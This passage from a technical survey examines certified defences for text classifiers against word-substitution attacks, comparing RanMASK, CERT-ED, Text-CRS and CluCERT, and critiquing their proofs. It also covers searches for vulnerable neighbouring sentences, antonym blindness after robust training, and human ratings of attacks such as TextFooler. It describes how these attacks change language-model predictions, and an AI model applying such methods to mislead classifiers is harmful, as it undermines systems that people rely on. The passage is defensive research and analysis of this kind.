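This calculation is also anchored. If 200 words can each move by d, the total is about 14d rather than 200d. With σ = 1 and a 95% vote against 5%, the certificate could cover all 200 words if none moved by more than 0.116. In the same experiments, UniT certified 91.24% of texts on Yelp, compared with 88.60% for CISS, and 84.32% on AG, a news dataset, compared with 82.47% for CISS.

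All these certificates still depend on knowing which substitutes the attacker may use. Bouri and colleagues call this assumption "often unrealistic", although their own guarantee also uses a predefined list. To handle attacks that use unlisted words, Ye and colleagues mention adding the unknown-word token to every synonym set, a remedy they call naive. Because SAFER treats synonymy as mutual, this token would put every word within two steps of every other, so the whole vocabulary would form a single synonym component.

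## Smoothing certificates that count edits or measure distance

A certificate can avoid the problem of unlisted substitutes by not using a synonym list. If the random noise hides words instead of swapping them for synonyms, the proof needs only the number of words the attacker changed. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) built such a method, RanMASK, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. They argued that a defender can't know the attacker's synonyms in advance. Jin and colleagues' attack may have 50 candidate synonyms for a single word, and BERT-Attack generates new candidates for each text.

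### Hiding most of the words

RanMASK makes many copies of a text. In each copy, it keeps k words at random and replaces the rest with a mask, the placeholder that BERT learns to fill in during pretraining. As in SAFER, the classifier trains on copies with the same kind of noise, and the final prediction is the majority label across the copies.

Suppose the text has L words and the attacker changes d of them. There are C(L,k) equally likely choices of which words to keep, and C(L−d,k) of them avoid every changed position. The kept words therefore miss all the changes with probability

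C(L−d,k) / C(L,k).

When they do, the original and the attacked text produce the same masked copy, and the classifier gives both the same label. Only the remaining share of copies, Δ = 1 − C(L−d,k)/C(L,k), can change the vote. For a text of 100 words with 10 kept and 5 changed, the probability of missing every change is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58.

At most 42% of the copies can switch labels, so a label that wins more than 92% of the vote is sure to keep its majority. With seven changes, only 47% of the copies are guaranteed to keep their labels, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough for a certificate.

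RanMASK's own test is more lenient. A copy that contains a changed word costs the correct label a vote only if it voted for that label before the change. If β is the share of such copies that did, and p is the correct label's share of all copies, the test is

p − βΔ > 0.5.

Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over random choices of changed positions. The estimate was very close to p, so they used p instead. This substitution lowers the required vote in the example from 92% to 86%.

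But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. Suppose one word in a 100-word review is decisive, so the classifier labels every copy that keeps it positive, along with 53.3% of the others. The positive share is then 58%. For one change Δ is 0.1, so the test gives 0.58 − 0.058 = 0.522 and the review is certified. If the attacker replaces the decisive word and all the copies that keep the replacement turn negative, the positive share falls to 48%. The published radii use p for β, so they are estimates more than guarantees. Setting β to 1 would rule out this error but make the radii smaller.

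The table gives the median radius, which is the number of changed words that the test certifies for at least half of the texts. The AG News stories average 43 words.

| Dataset | Share of words masked | Accuracy on unaltered text | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News (topics) | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| AG News (topics) | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
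| SST-2 (sentiment) | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90% | 49.6% | none |

A news story has many words that reveal its topic, so a few usually remain visible after masking. But if "love" is the only positive word in a short review and masking hides 90% of the words, nine in ten masked copies give no clue that the review is positive.

### Any word will do

The proof does not depend on what the new words are. A radius of one around "the film was good" includes "the film was decent", "the film was g00d" and even "the film was bad", so a valid certificate would again require at least one of these sentences to be labelled wrongly. Zeng and colleagues' theorem requires the altered text to be similar enough to the original, but the formula does not use this condition, so the bound holds without it.

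The certificate compares the final text with the original, as an anchored set does, so a chain of synonyms at one position counts as one change. It does not limit how far a single word's meaning can move, but a valid certificate of radius d covers every anchored set with a count budget of d, whatever substitution lists the attacker uses.

RanMASK also shows that accuracy under attack can be a poor guide to the certified guarantee. On AG News, the version that masked only 5% of the words has a certified radius close to zero, yet it kept 68.6% accuracy under Jin and colleagues' attack, compared with 51.9% for the version that masked 90%. The attack relies on small changes in the classifier's confidence, and with so little masking, nearly all the masked copies get the same label, so there are no changes to detect. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the classifier's raw scores instead of counting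 votes, accuracy fell to 13.2% with 5% masking and 47.3% with 90%. The same change lowered SAFER's accuracy from 78.6% to 26.1%.

### Counting insertions and deletions

RanMASK compares texts position by position, so its certificate doesn't cover texts of a different length, such as "the film was not good" when the original is "the film was good". *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

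CERT-ED deletes each word independently with probability q and closes the gaps, so the random copies don't reveal where the missing words stood. If the attacker substitutes r words, the noise deletes all of them with probability qʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original. No label's share of the vote can then move by more than 1 − qʳ. The correct label with share p_y stays ahead of the runner-up with share p_B if

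p_y − p_B > 2(1 − qʳ).

Insertions work similarly, because the noise may delete the inserted words and leave the original ones. The proof shows that substitutions are the worst case, so the same r covers any mixture of edits. With a deletion rate of 90% and a vote of 95% to 5%, the radius is 5. The bounds would allow 6 edits if the attacker could only insert words, and 21 if the attacker could only delete them. The deletion bound is larger because the noise already deletes words.

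Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, picking the best of three noise levels for each. LUN and SatNews are collections of unreliable and satirical news. RanMASK's radius only counts substitutions.

| Dataset | Average words | CERT-ED accuracy | CERT-ED median radius | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 93.3% | 2 | 93.9% | 2 |
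| IMDB | 231 | 88.3% | 2 | 86.9% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 97.8% | 6 | 97.7% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 98.3% | 6 | 97.9% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 92.1% | 8 | 90.1% | 7 |

The film reviews and spam emails are almost equally long, and both methods used 90% noise on them, but the radius for spam is three times as large. Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while fake news detection typically relies on features spread through the text. They list this as a limitation because a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks.

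For the median film review, CERT-ED's certificate covers at least 3 × 10¹⁴ texts, far fewer than the 10³¹ variants in Jia and colleagues' product set. Neither set contains the other, because the product set allows changes to every word that has a synonym, while CERT-ED's set allows only two edits, which can introduce any word.

CERT-ED's guarantee against insertions didn't always help against attacks that use them. Under Clare, an attack that can insert, replace and merge words, CERT-ED scored 67.9% on AG News and RanMASK scored 77.3%. The comparison favours RanMASK, the slower defence, because Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. CERT-ED runs about three times as fast, so Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to it and 4,253 to RanMASK.

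### What a chain of edits can reach

Edit distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from x to z is never greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. A chain of r single edits therefore can't end more than r edits from where it began. A longer chain can also stay within r edits of its start, because several edits may fall on the same word.

| Text | Edits made so far | Edit distance from the original |
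|---|---|---|
| the film was good | 0 | 0 |
| the film was decent | 1 | 1 |
| the film was adequate | 2 | 1 |
| the film was mediocre | 3 | 1 |
| the film was very mediocre | 4 | 2 |
| film was very mediocre | 5 | 3 |

With a radius of two, the certificate covers the first five texts and excludes the last. The attacker can take as many steps as they like, provided the result is within two edits of the original. This strictly limits drift that builds up across a text. In a long review that calls the acting, the script and the music good, an attacker can't change all three to "fine", but can still insert "not" before two of them.

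A certificate with a larger radius would allow the three mild changes, but it would also allow three reversals, because edit distance cannot distinguish between them. *AdaptDel* (2025) and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) still use edit distance.

### Adding up synonym ranks

Text-CRS's budget also depends on the size of each change. Its staircase-shaped noise favours closer synonyms. Zhang and colleagues rank a word's synonyms by cosine similarity, with the word itself at rank 0, and the probability of drawing a word falls by a constant factor with each rank. In their illustration, "excellent" has rank 1 for "good" and "admirable" has rank 4, so "excellent" is drawn about 37% as often as "good" itself, and "admirable" about 2% as often.

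If the attacker replaces word i with its synonym of rank aᵢ, the size of the whole attack is the ℓ₁ norm, which here is simply the sum

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ.

The certificate covers every attack whose sum is no larger than

max{ ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε), −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε },

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels and ε sets how steeply the noise falls off. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 5 divided by the size of the synonym list. With a list of 100 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the radius is 46. The attacker could replace 46 words with their closest synonyms, or 11 words with their fourth closest, or one word with its forty-sixth.

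So the radius does limit the total displacement across words, which a count budget can't do. In the running example, suppose "movie" and "fine" have rank 1, and "picture" and "decent" have rank 2. The sums are:

| | good | fine | decent |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| movie | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| picture | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A radius of two covers six of the nine sentences. "The movie was fine" qualifies even though it changes two words, because both changes are small. A count budget of one would exclude it, and a budget of two would also include "the picture was decent".

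Ranks are a rough measure of meaning, however, because a word's closest synonym may be a near-perfect match or already a poor substitute. The attacker can also use the whole budget on one word, and the forty-sixth nearest neighbour of "good" is unlikely to be a synonym.

The proof also seems to require more structure than real synonym lists have. A smoothed classifier that receives "decent" in place of "good" has no access to the original word, so it draws its noise from the ranking around "decent". The sum of ranks works as a distance only if that ranking is the one around "good" shifted by two places, but nearest-neighbour lists are rarely shifted copies of one another.

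### Distance between word vectors

Text-CRS has a separate certificate for insertions that measures distance in the embedding space. It adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors and shuffles the word order. The certificate covers an attack only if it stays within a limit on the distance between the old and new vectors and a limit on how far words move from their original positions. Since every type of edit changes vectors, positions or both, Zhang and colleagues also apply this certificate to substitutions, deletions and reordering.

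The limit on position changes seriously restricts which insertions and deletions Text-CRS can certify. Deleting the first word of a 40-word text that fills the model's input moves each of the other 39 words by one place and the resulting blank by 39, a total of 78. The limit can't exceed the length of the text, 40. An appendix to CERT-ED shows that, in general, Text-CRS can't guarantee safety against one arbitrary insertion or deletion in any text longer than two words. An edit near the end of the text moves words less in total and may still fall within the limit. Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 90.8% for insertions and 91.4% for deletions on IMDB with BERT, but these figures don't cover insertions or deletions at every position.

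The limit on vector distance is also restrictive. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a radius of 2 in BERT's embedding space would cover about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five closest neighbours, and about 11% of those drawn from its fifty closest.

The table applies each budget to three changes to "the film was good".

| Budget | the film was bad | the film was not good | the movie was fine |
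|---|---|---|---|
| Changed positions (RanMASK) | 1 | not covered | 2 |
| Edit distance (CERT-ED) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of synonym ranks (Text-CRS) | not covered unless "bad" is on the list | not covered | 2 |
| Embedding distance (Text-CRS, for insertions) | distance from "good" to "bad" | distance between the vectors, plus a limit on movement | combined distance of the two substitutions |

Under the first two budgets, the harmless rewording in the last column is a larger change than a reversal of the verdict. Embedding distance could rank the two correctly, but only if the vectors separate praise from criticism. Otherwise, reversing the verdict would use little of the budget, even though that change matters most to a sentiment classifier.

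### Filtering the text before certifying it

CluCERT, which Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, returns to counting changed words but tries to make the random copies more meaningful. It needs only a language model's answers, so it can work with a closed model through a paid interface. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model grades the importance of each word, and CluCERT keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
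2. It hides a random selection of the remaining words and fills the gaps with substitutes from WordNet (a dictionary that groups synonyms), nearby words in an embedding space and specialist word lists.
3. It turns each copy into a vector, groups similar copies into clusters and discards all but the largest cluster. A similarity threshold removes copies that stray too far from the input.
4. The language model answers for each remaining copy, and the most common answer wins.
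5. CluCERT computes a radius from the vote, using RanMASK's formula for the chance of missing every change.

Wang and colleagues tested it with ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model, on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. GSM8K contains math word problems. SelfDenoise is a 2024 method in which a language model fills in the masked words. The rival methods also received the filtered text. The radii are averages.

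| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Most of CluCERT's gain over RanMASK comes from the substitutes, and clustering adds a little more. CluCERT is also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, because looking up a synonym is much faster than generating one with a language model.

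Wang and colleagues state that they compute the radius on the filtered text. The guarantee therefore applies to a shortened text that the attacker never sees, and it holds for the full sentence only if changing d words there changes at most d words after filtering. Suppose the filter reduces "this is a good film" to "good film". If an attacker changes "a" to "no", the filter might reduce the new sentence, "this is no good film", to "no good". Both positions now differ although the attacker changed only one word, so a certificate of radius one for "good film" doesn't cover the result.

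The substitutes cause a problem even if the filter is perfectly stable. RanMASK's proof works because hiding a changed word removes all trace of it. CluCERT's proof makes the same assumption, but CluCERT looks up the substitute in WordNet as a synonym of the hidden word, so the substitute depends on that word. If the attacker changes "good" to "bad", the gap may be filled with "fine" in copies of the original and "awful" in copies of the attacked text. The copies then differ even though the changed word was hidden, so the formula for Δ no longer limits the effect on the vote. SelfDenoise avoids this if its language model sees only the masked text.

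Clustering could loosen the limit further. Suppose an attack can affect 200 of 1,000 copies, and clustering discards 500 of the others. The affected share rises from 20% to 40%, but the formula still uses 20%. Wang and colleagues assume that clustering raises the correct answer's share of the vote, and prove that it then enlarges the radius. Their proof doesn't show that the larger radius is valid for the attacked text.

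The average radius of 1.16 on GSM8K illustrates these doubts. A radius of one covers every replacement of a single word, including a change from 12 apples to 15. In most word problems that changes the correct answer, so a model that solves both versions can't qualify for the certificate. One possible explanation for the result is that a number has few synonyms, so the filled-in copies of the original keep the 12 and the model keeps giving the same answer. If so, the vote is evidence that the answer is stable under synonym noise, but the certificate also covers changes to the number.

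## Moving the centre: certificates at neighbouring sentences

A certificate for "the film was good" covers "the film was decent", but a reviewer may also write "the film was decent" as the original sentence. That sentence then has its own synonym lists and perturbation set, and needs its own certificate. Anchoring prevents chains of substitutions within one perturbation set, but a chain can still run through the sets of several sentences, each of which is a valid original.

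### Why certificates run out along a chain

Take a chain of sentences x₀, x₁, …, xₖ in which each sentence lies in the perturbation set of the one before it. Suppose one classifier f has a valid certificate at every sentence except perhaps the last. The certificate at x₀ gives f(x₁) = f(x₀), the certificate at x₁ gives f(x₂) = f(x₁), and so on. Therefore

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₖ).

If x₀ and xₖ have different correct labels, a classifier that gets both right must change its label somewhere along the chain, and the sentence just before the change can't have a valid certificate. A tighter proof method would not help, because the classifier gives a variant of that sentence a different label. Retraining can only change where in the chain this happens.

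In the running example, suppose the synonym links run both ways and "mediocre" has a score of 0.1. The threshold remains 0.4, and the noun can still move the score by 0.1 either way.

| Sentence | Allowed adjectives | Scores in its perturbation set | Label | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was good | good, decent, fine | 0.5 to 1.1 | positive | yes |
| the film was decent | decent, good, adequate | 0.2 to 1.1 | positive | no |
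| the film was adequate | adequate, decent, mediocre | 0.0 to 0.7 | negative | no |
| the film was mediocre | mediocre, adequate | 0.0 to 0.4 | negative | yes |

The classifier labels "the film was decent" correctly, but its prediction there can't be certified because one of the sentence's variants, "the film was adequate", scores 0.3. Readers may disagree about whether "adequate" is praise, but the argument holds either way. If the classifier labelled "adequate" positive, the label would change between "adequate" and "mediocre" instead, and neither of those two sentences could be certified.

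Certified accuracy therefore depends on where the test sentences lie. This classifier would have a certified accuracy of 100% on a test set of the first and last sentences in the table, and 0% on a test set of the middle two.

### Direction, filters and budgets

Nearest-neighbour lists need not be mutual. If "adequate" is on the list for "decent" but "decent" isn't on the list for "adequate", the scores around "the film was adequate" run only from 0.0 to 0.4, so that sentence keeps its certificate and only "the film was decent" must lose one.

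A related result holds regardless of the direction of the links. If two certified sentences have a variant in common, they must have the same label, because each certificate guarantees that the variant has the same label as the original sentence. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves the equivalent for inputs such as images, showing that two inputs that are robust up to distance ε and have different labels must be more than 2ε apart. Edit distance is always a whole number, so two texts with certificates of radius r and different labels must be at least 2r + 1 edits apart. CERT-ED's median radius on film reviews was 2, so a positive and a negative review that both have that radius differ by at least five edits.

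Certificates based on edit distance also partly carry over to neighbouring texts. By the triangle inequality, a radius of r at one text guarantees a radius of at least r − 1 at every text one edit away. Certificates based on synonym lists don't carry over this way. A certificate for "the film was good" covers every substitution the lists allow, but it doesn't provide one for the neighbouring sentence "the film was decent".

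The language-model filter that Jia and colleagues used compares each replacement with the original sentence, so the comparison starts afresh when an altered sentence becomes the original. Each step can make the text up to about 148 times less probable and still pass, so three steps could make it about 3 million times less probable. The filter can also turn a two-way link into a one-way link, because replacing a common phrase with an odd one may fail the test while the reverse change always passes. The 19,122-word class comes from unfiltered lists, so it doesn't prove that a chain connects any two particular sentences.

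A count budget doesn't break the chain, because the count restarts at each new original sentence. With randomized smoothing, the argument holds only with high probability. If each certificate has a 1% chance of being false, a chain that relies on three of them has up to a 3% chance of failing.

### Does this make certification pointless?

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that every classifier that uses more than one label has inputs at which it isn't robust. For categorical inputs, such as words, this holds as soon as one item may change to any value. It holds for text because changing one word at a time can turn any sentence into any other of the same length. Certificates that allow any replacement word therefore can't hold at every sentence, even at a radius of one word and without a chain of synonyms.

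Their simplest example is a classifier with a single number as input, which they trained on five points. Its label changes at about 0.6946, and the nearest training point is 0.7. The classifier is robust at all five training points to any change smaller than 0.0054, but at the point where the label changes it isn't robust to any change, however small.

Their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" goes too far, because a certificate covers one input and stays valid when another input has none. Their argument does show that we can't infer that a classifier is robust everywhere because it passed at a sample of inputs. For synonym lists, even the impossibility result has an exception. A classifier can be robust at every sentence and still use two labels if no chain connects sentences with different labels.

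Another option is to let the classifier abstain. Leino and colleagues add an extra output, ⊥, for inputs that the network can't certify. They call a network globally robust if any two inputs within a set distance either get the same label or at least one of them gets ⊥. Their method correctly labelled and certified 63% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, so a network can meet this requirement without abstaining on every input.

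*Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes that any classifier can be converted in this way by keeping its answers where they are stable and returning ⊥ elsewhere. In the running example, the four answers become positive, ⊥, ⊥ and negative, so every path along the chain from a positive label to a negative one passes through ⊥. But the converted classifier also returns ⊥ for "the film was decent", which the original labelled correctly.

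*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) proposes a milder requirement, that only predictions above a certain confidence must be robust, and computes the lowest confidence level at which this requirement holds. If confidence in the running example means distance from the threshold of 0.4, that level is 0.3, because the most confident prediction without a certificate, "The movie was decent", scores 0.7.

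### How close the vulnerable sentences are

The chain argument shows that uncertified sentences exist but not how near they lie to real text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, searched for them around 872 film-review sentences from SST-2. For each test sentence, the search went as follows:

1. Choose a pair of listed synonyms, such as "bad" and "unhealthy", one of which appears in the sentence. The search prefers the pair whose words get the most different predictions when the classifier reads each of them alone.
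2. Hide one word at a time and ask a masked language model, DistilBERT, to fill the gap. Keep at most about 20 suggestions for each gap, all of them at least 5% as probable as the best one.
3. Repeat this on the new sentences, until up to k words differ from the test sentence.
4. Look for a neighbour whose label changes when one synonym in the pair replaces the other. Zhang and colleagues call such a sentence vulnerable.

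They checked every neighbour for k = 2, but there were too many to check for k = 6. There, they kept only the 20 most promising sentences after each round, favouring those where the two synonyms pushed the prediction towards opposite labels.

One test sentence says that a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". Changing "grease" to "musicals" produced a vulnerable neighbour. A robustly trained bag-of-words network labelled this neighbour negative with 60% confidence, but replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" changed the label to positive with 67% confidence.

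The robust bag-of-words network, CNN and LSTM were trained with interval bounds. The robust Transformer was trained with Xu and colleagues' linear bounds against up to six substitutions. The table compares the searches with two ordinary attacks, which try to change the label of the test sentence itself. Each figure is the share of sentences on which the search or attack succeeded.

| Network and training | Genetic attack | BAE attack | Neighbours with up to 2 changes | Neighbours with up to 6 changes |
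|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, ordinary | 57.0% | 69.7% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| CNN, ordinary | 62.0% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| LSTM, ordinary | 60.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 73.0% | 74.3% | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| BERT, ordinary | 41.0% | 61.5% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Bag of words, robust | 28.0% | 63.1% | 81.5% | 88.4% |
| CNN, robust | 23.0% | 64.4% | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| LSTM, robust | 24.0% | 61.0% | 62.9% | 77.5% |
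| Transformer, robust | 56.0% | 71.6% | 91.2% | 96.2% |

For the robust CNN and Transformer, the wider search found a vulnerable neighbour for about 96% of test sentences, after changing 1.3 words on average. Ordinary attacks on the same two networks succeeded between 23.0% and 71.6% of the time. The robust LSTM did much better, especially when at most two words were changed.

Vulnerable neighbours are common, but finding them takes some searching. When Zhang and colleagues used the same language model to replace up to six words at random, they found a vulnerable neighbour for only 15.2% to 25.1% of sentences across the four robust networks.

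The synonym pairs came from the same lists used in the robust training. No proof method can therefore certify a vulnerable neighbour over those lists, unless a filter removes the swap in that sentence. The test sentences may not have had certificates either. Zhang and colleagues describe the robust networks as provably robust to these synonyms on the test set, but Xu and colleagues certified only 77.4% of the sentences for their Transformer.

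The figures for ordinary attacks are also limited evidence, because the genetic attack ran on only 100 sentences and BAE can use words outside the lists. In the review about the school production, BAE replaced "bad" with "great" and counted the new positive label as a success. BAE's 71.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a certificate would have failed.

The neighbours need not mean the same as the test sentence. "Musicals" is not a synonym of "grease", and another search turned "the film suffers from a lack of humor" into "the film derives from a lot of humor". Because the path to a neighbour is not a chain of synonyms, the study measures how soon protection ends when the original sentence changes, not synonym drift. To measure drift, the search would have to reach the neighbours through listed synonyms alone.

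Some vulnerable neighbours lie near the decision boundary, where any difference between two synonyms can change the prediction. An LSTM classified "a sometimes disturbing film" as negative with 62% confidence, but as positive with 55% confidence when "occasionally" replaced "sometimes". Other swaps caused larger changes. Replacing "young" with "juvenile" in a sentence praising a "moderately serious look at young women" changed the prediction from positive with 94% confidence to negative with 81% confidence. The correct label might also change with that swap, and annotators saw the same sentiment before and after a swap in only 71% of the vulnerable sentences they checked.

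Zhang and colleagues also used neighbouring sentences to measure gender bias. In a filtered test set with only two suitable sentences, replacing "actor" with "actress" seemed to make an LSTM's predictions slightly more negative. Across 141,780 neighbours with up to three changed words, the same replacement made predictions more positive on average. A few test sentences can evidently misrepresent how a classifier treats a pair of words.

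### When a classifier stops noticing

A classifier can also keep its certificate at every sentence in a chain by giving the first and last sentences the same label. Training that rewards stable predictions may encourage this, because it includes no small changes that should alter the label.

Researchers first studied the problem in images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes inputs where only the prediction changes from inputs where only the correct label changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares two changes to a photograph that are the same size by the usual distance measure, one invisible and the other altering what the picture shows. A classifier that is robust to all changes of that size ignores both, so it misses the second.

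Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested for the same trade-off in text. They call a model fickle if its prediction changes when the correct label doesn't, and obstinate if its prediction stays the same when the correct label changes. One model correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. It still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence, after "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them.

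They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with SAFER's random synonym substitutions for 15 rounds, then attacked them in two ways. The synonym attack could change any number of words and succeeded if the prediction changed. The antonym attack could change one word, using antonyms from WordNet, and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and QQP and MRPC ask whether two texts mean the same. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. BAT is the remedy Chen and colleagues propose, and the table shows whichever of its two versions did better on most tests.

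| Task and model | Antonyms, ordinary training | Antonyms, SAFER | Antonyms, BAT | Synonyms, ordinary training | Synonyms, SAFER | Synonyms, BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 57.5% | 63.3% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 10.6% | 25.7% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 55.9% | 67.2% | 33.0% | 30.9% | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| QQP, BERT | 44.9% | 50.1% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 40.5% | 46.1% | 13.0% | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.9% |
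| MRPC, BERT | 67.8% | 77.2% | 45.2% | 8.2% | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| SNLI, BERT | 69.9% | 72.1% | 44.2% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 15.5% |

SAFER training sharply reduced the success of synonym attacks in every case, but raised the success of antonym attacks by between 2 and 11 points. On MNLI, smaller training batches strengthened both effects. Accuracy on unaltered text barely changed, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

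Most of the obstinacy was there before any robust training, however, and some of it may not be a real failure, because an antonym doesn't always change the correct label. If the weather is bad instead of great, "we should go out and have fun" still implies outdoor activities. An attack that looks for swaps the model ignores could easily pick out cases like this, so the difference between training methods is better evidence than the absolute rates.

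The trade-off also depends on the kind of robust training. With A2T, a conventional form of adversarial training, the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT fell from 44.9% to 36.3% on QQP. In the other three comparisons on MNLI and QQP, the rate changed by no more than two points. Chen and colleagues' figures clearly show greater vulnerability to antonyms only for SAFER, although their paper attributes it to both forms of robust training.

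One possible explanation is SAFER's noise, which makes words that share a noise set harder to tell apart. Another is the choice of word vectors. Chen and colleagues say they took synonyms from GloVe vectors and don't mention counter-fitting. If they used plain GloVe, some antonyms probably got onto the synonym lists, and training directly taught the models to ignore swaps between a word and its antonym.

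BAT creates one synonym variant x_f and one antonym variant x_o of each training text x. It then adds a penalty based on distances d between the model's internal summaries of the texts:

max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o)).

The penalty is zero only when the antonym variant is farther from the original than the synonym variant by at least the margin m. This lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 57.5% to 34.3% on MNLI, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. However, it lost more than half of SAFER's gain against synonym attacks, and BAT provides no certificate.

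In principle, a classifier can be certified at "the film was good" and still react to "bad", because an anchored set built from good substitution lists contains no antonyms. The two goals conflict when the lists are poor, or when a chain of substitutions leads from one word to the other. To label the two ends of a chain differently, the classifier must lack certificates somewhere in the middle, and training it to certify every sentence works against that.

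The result can also depend on how closely the test edits resemble the training edits. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a "not" instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER training increased obstinacy on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside language. Its models learned to ignore extra pieces attached to a graph, because no attachment in training changed the answer. For one model on small graphs, testing with answer-changing edits inside the original graph revealed no loss of sensitivity. The paper recommends testing with edits of the same form as those used in training, which for a classifier trained on word swaps means word swaps that change the correct label.

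Language models that haven't had this kind of training can also miss decisive words. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models available in mid-2025 altered versions of 50 programming problems. In one experiment, they reversed a key word, such as "max" to "min", and ran the resulting code against the original problem's tests. They took failure as a sign that the model had adapted to the change, but the code failed in only 54% of cases. "Reasoning" versions of the models did no better.

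The 54% is a rough figure. Between 8% and 15% of the original problems were already too hard for the models, so some failures were ordinary mistakes. Ismailov and Asanova also applied up to ten reversals in a row, and a later one could undo an earlier one. But with a neutral function name in place of the descriptive one, the share of programs that still solved the original problem fell from 46% to 34%. This suggests that the models had partly been solving the familiar problem associated with the descriptive name.

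## Human judgements of substituted sentences

A classifier is right to ignore a substitution only if readers would ignore it too. People who build attacks and defences usually assume that readers would. Jin and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their attack, TextFooler, preserves meaning, grammar and the label a human would choose. In 2025 Bouri and Saoud still described a synonym attack as "maintaining the original meaning" of a review. Few people had checked the early claims. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists how many people rated each attack in its original paper: two for TextFooler, 20 for the 2018 genetic attack, and none for Jia and colleagues' version of it.

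### How readers rated attacked texts

In their 2020 survey, Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers altered texts beside the originals, with the differences highlighted. The texts came from 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed.

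People's judgements depend on how the question is worded. Earlier surveys asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning.

TextFooler takes each new word from the neighbours of the original word, so chains of synonyms can't explain its low score. It scores higher than the genetic attack, but Morris and colleagues think this is because it also checks the similarity of whole sentences, so the difference doesn't show that anchoring helps.

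An automatic grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts (50% for TextFooler and 32% for the genetic attack). One film review, "a grating, emaciated flick", became "a grates, lanky flick".

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgement. In a survey of word pairs, people generally agreed that a swap preserves meaning once the cosine similarity of the two word vectors reached 0.9. TextFooler had required only 0.5. After a survey of whole passages, they set the sentence-similarity limit at 0.98. The table shows the results of attacks on BERT after they added both limits and a grammar checker. MR is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

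| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning score, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning score, tightened limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, tightened limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on these datasets, and by at least 80 on SNLI and MNLI. The search method had much less effect. On MR, the genetic algorithm succeeded 95.0% of the time under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% under the tightened ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. However, the pass mark is a loose standard, because only about half of the ten workers chose the most common answer on an average item.

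Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, asked crowd workers to judge one word swap at a time, because people may not read closely when comparing two long texts that differ by a few words. For each of four attacks, workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 swaps inside an 11-word fragment. They rated how far they agreed that the swap preserves meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

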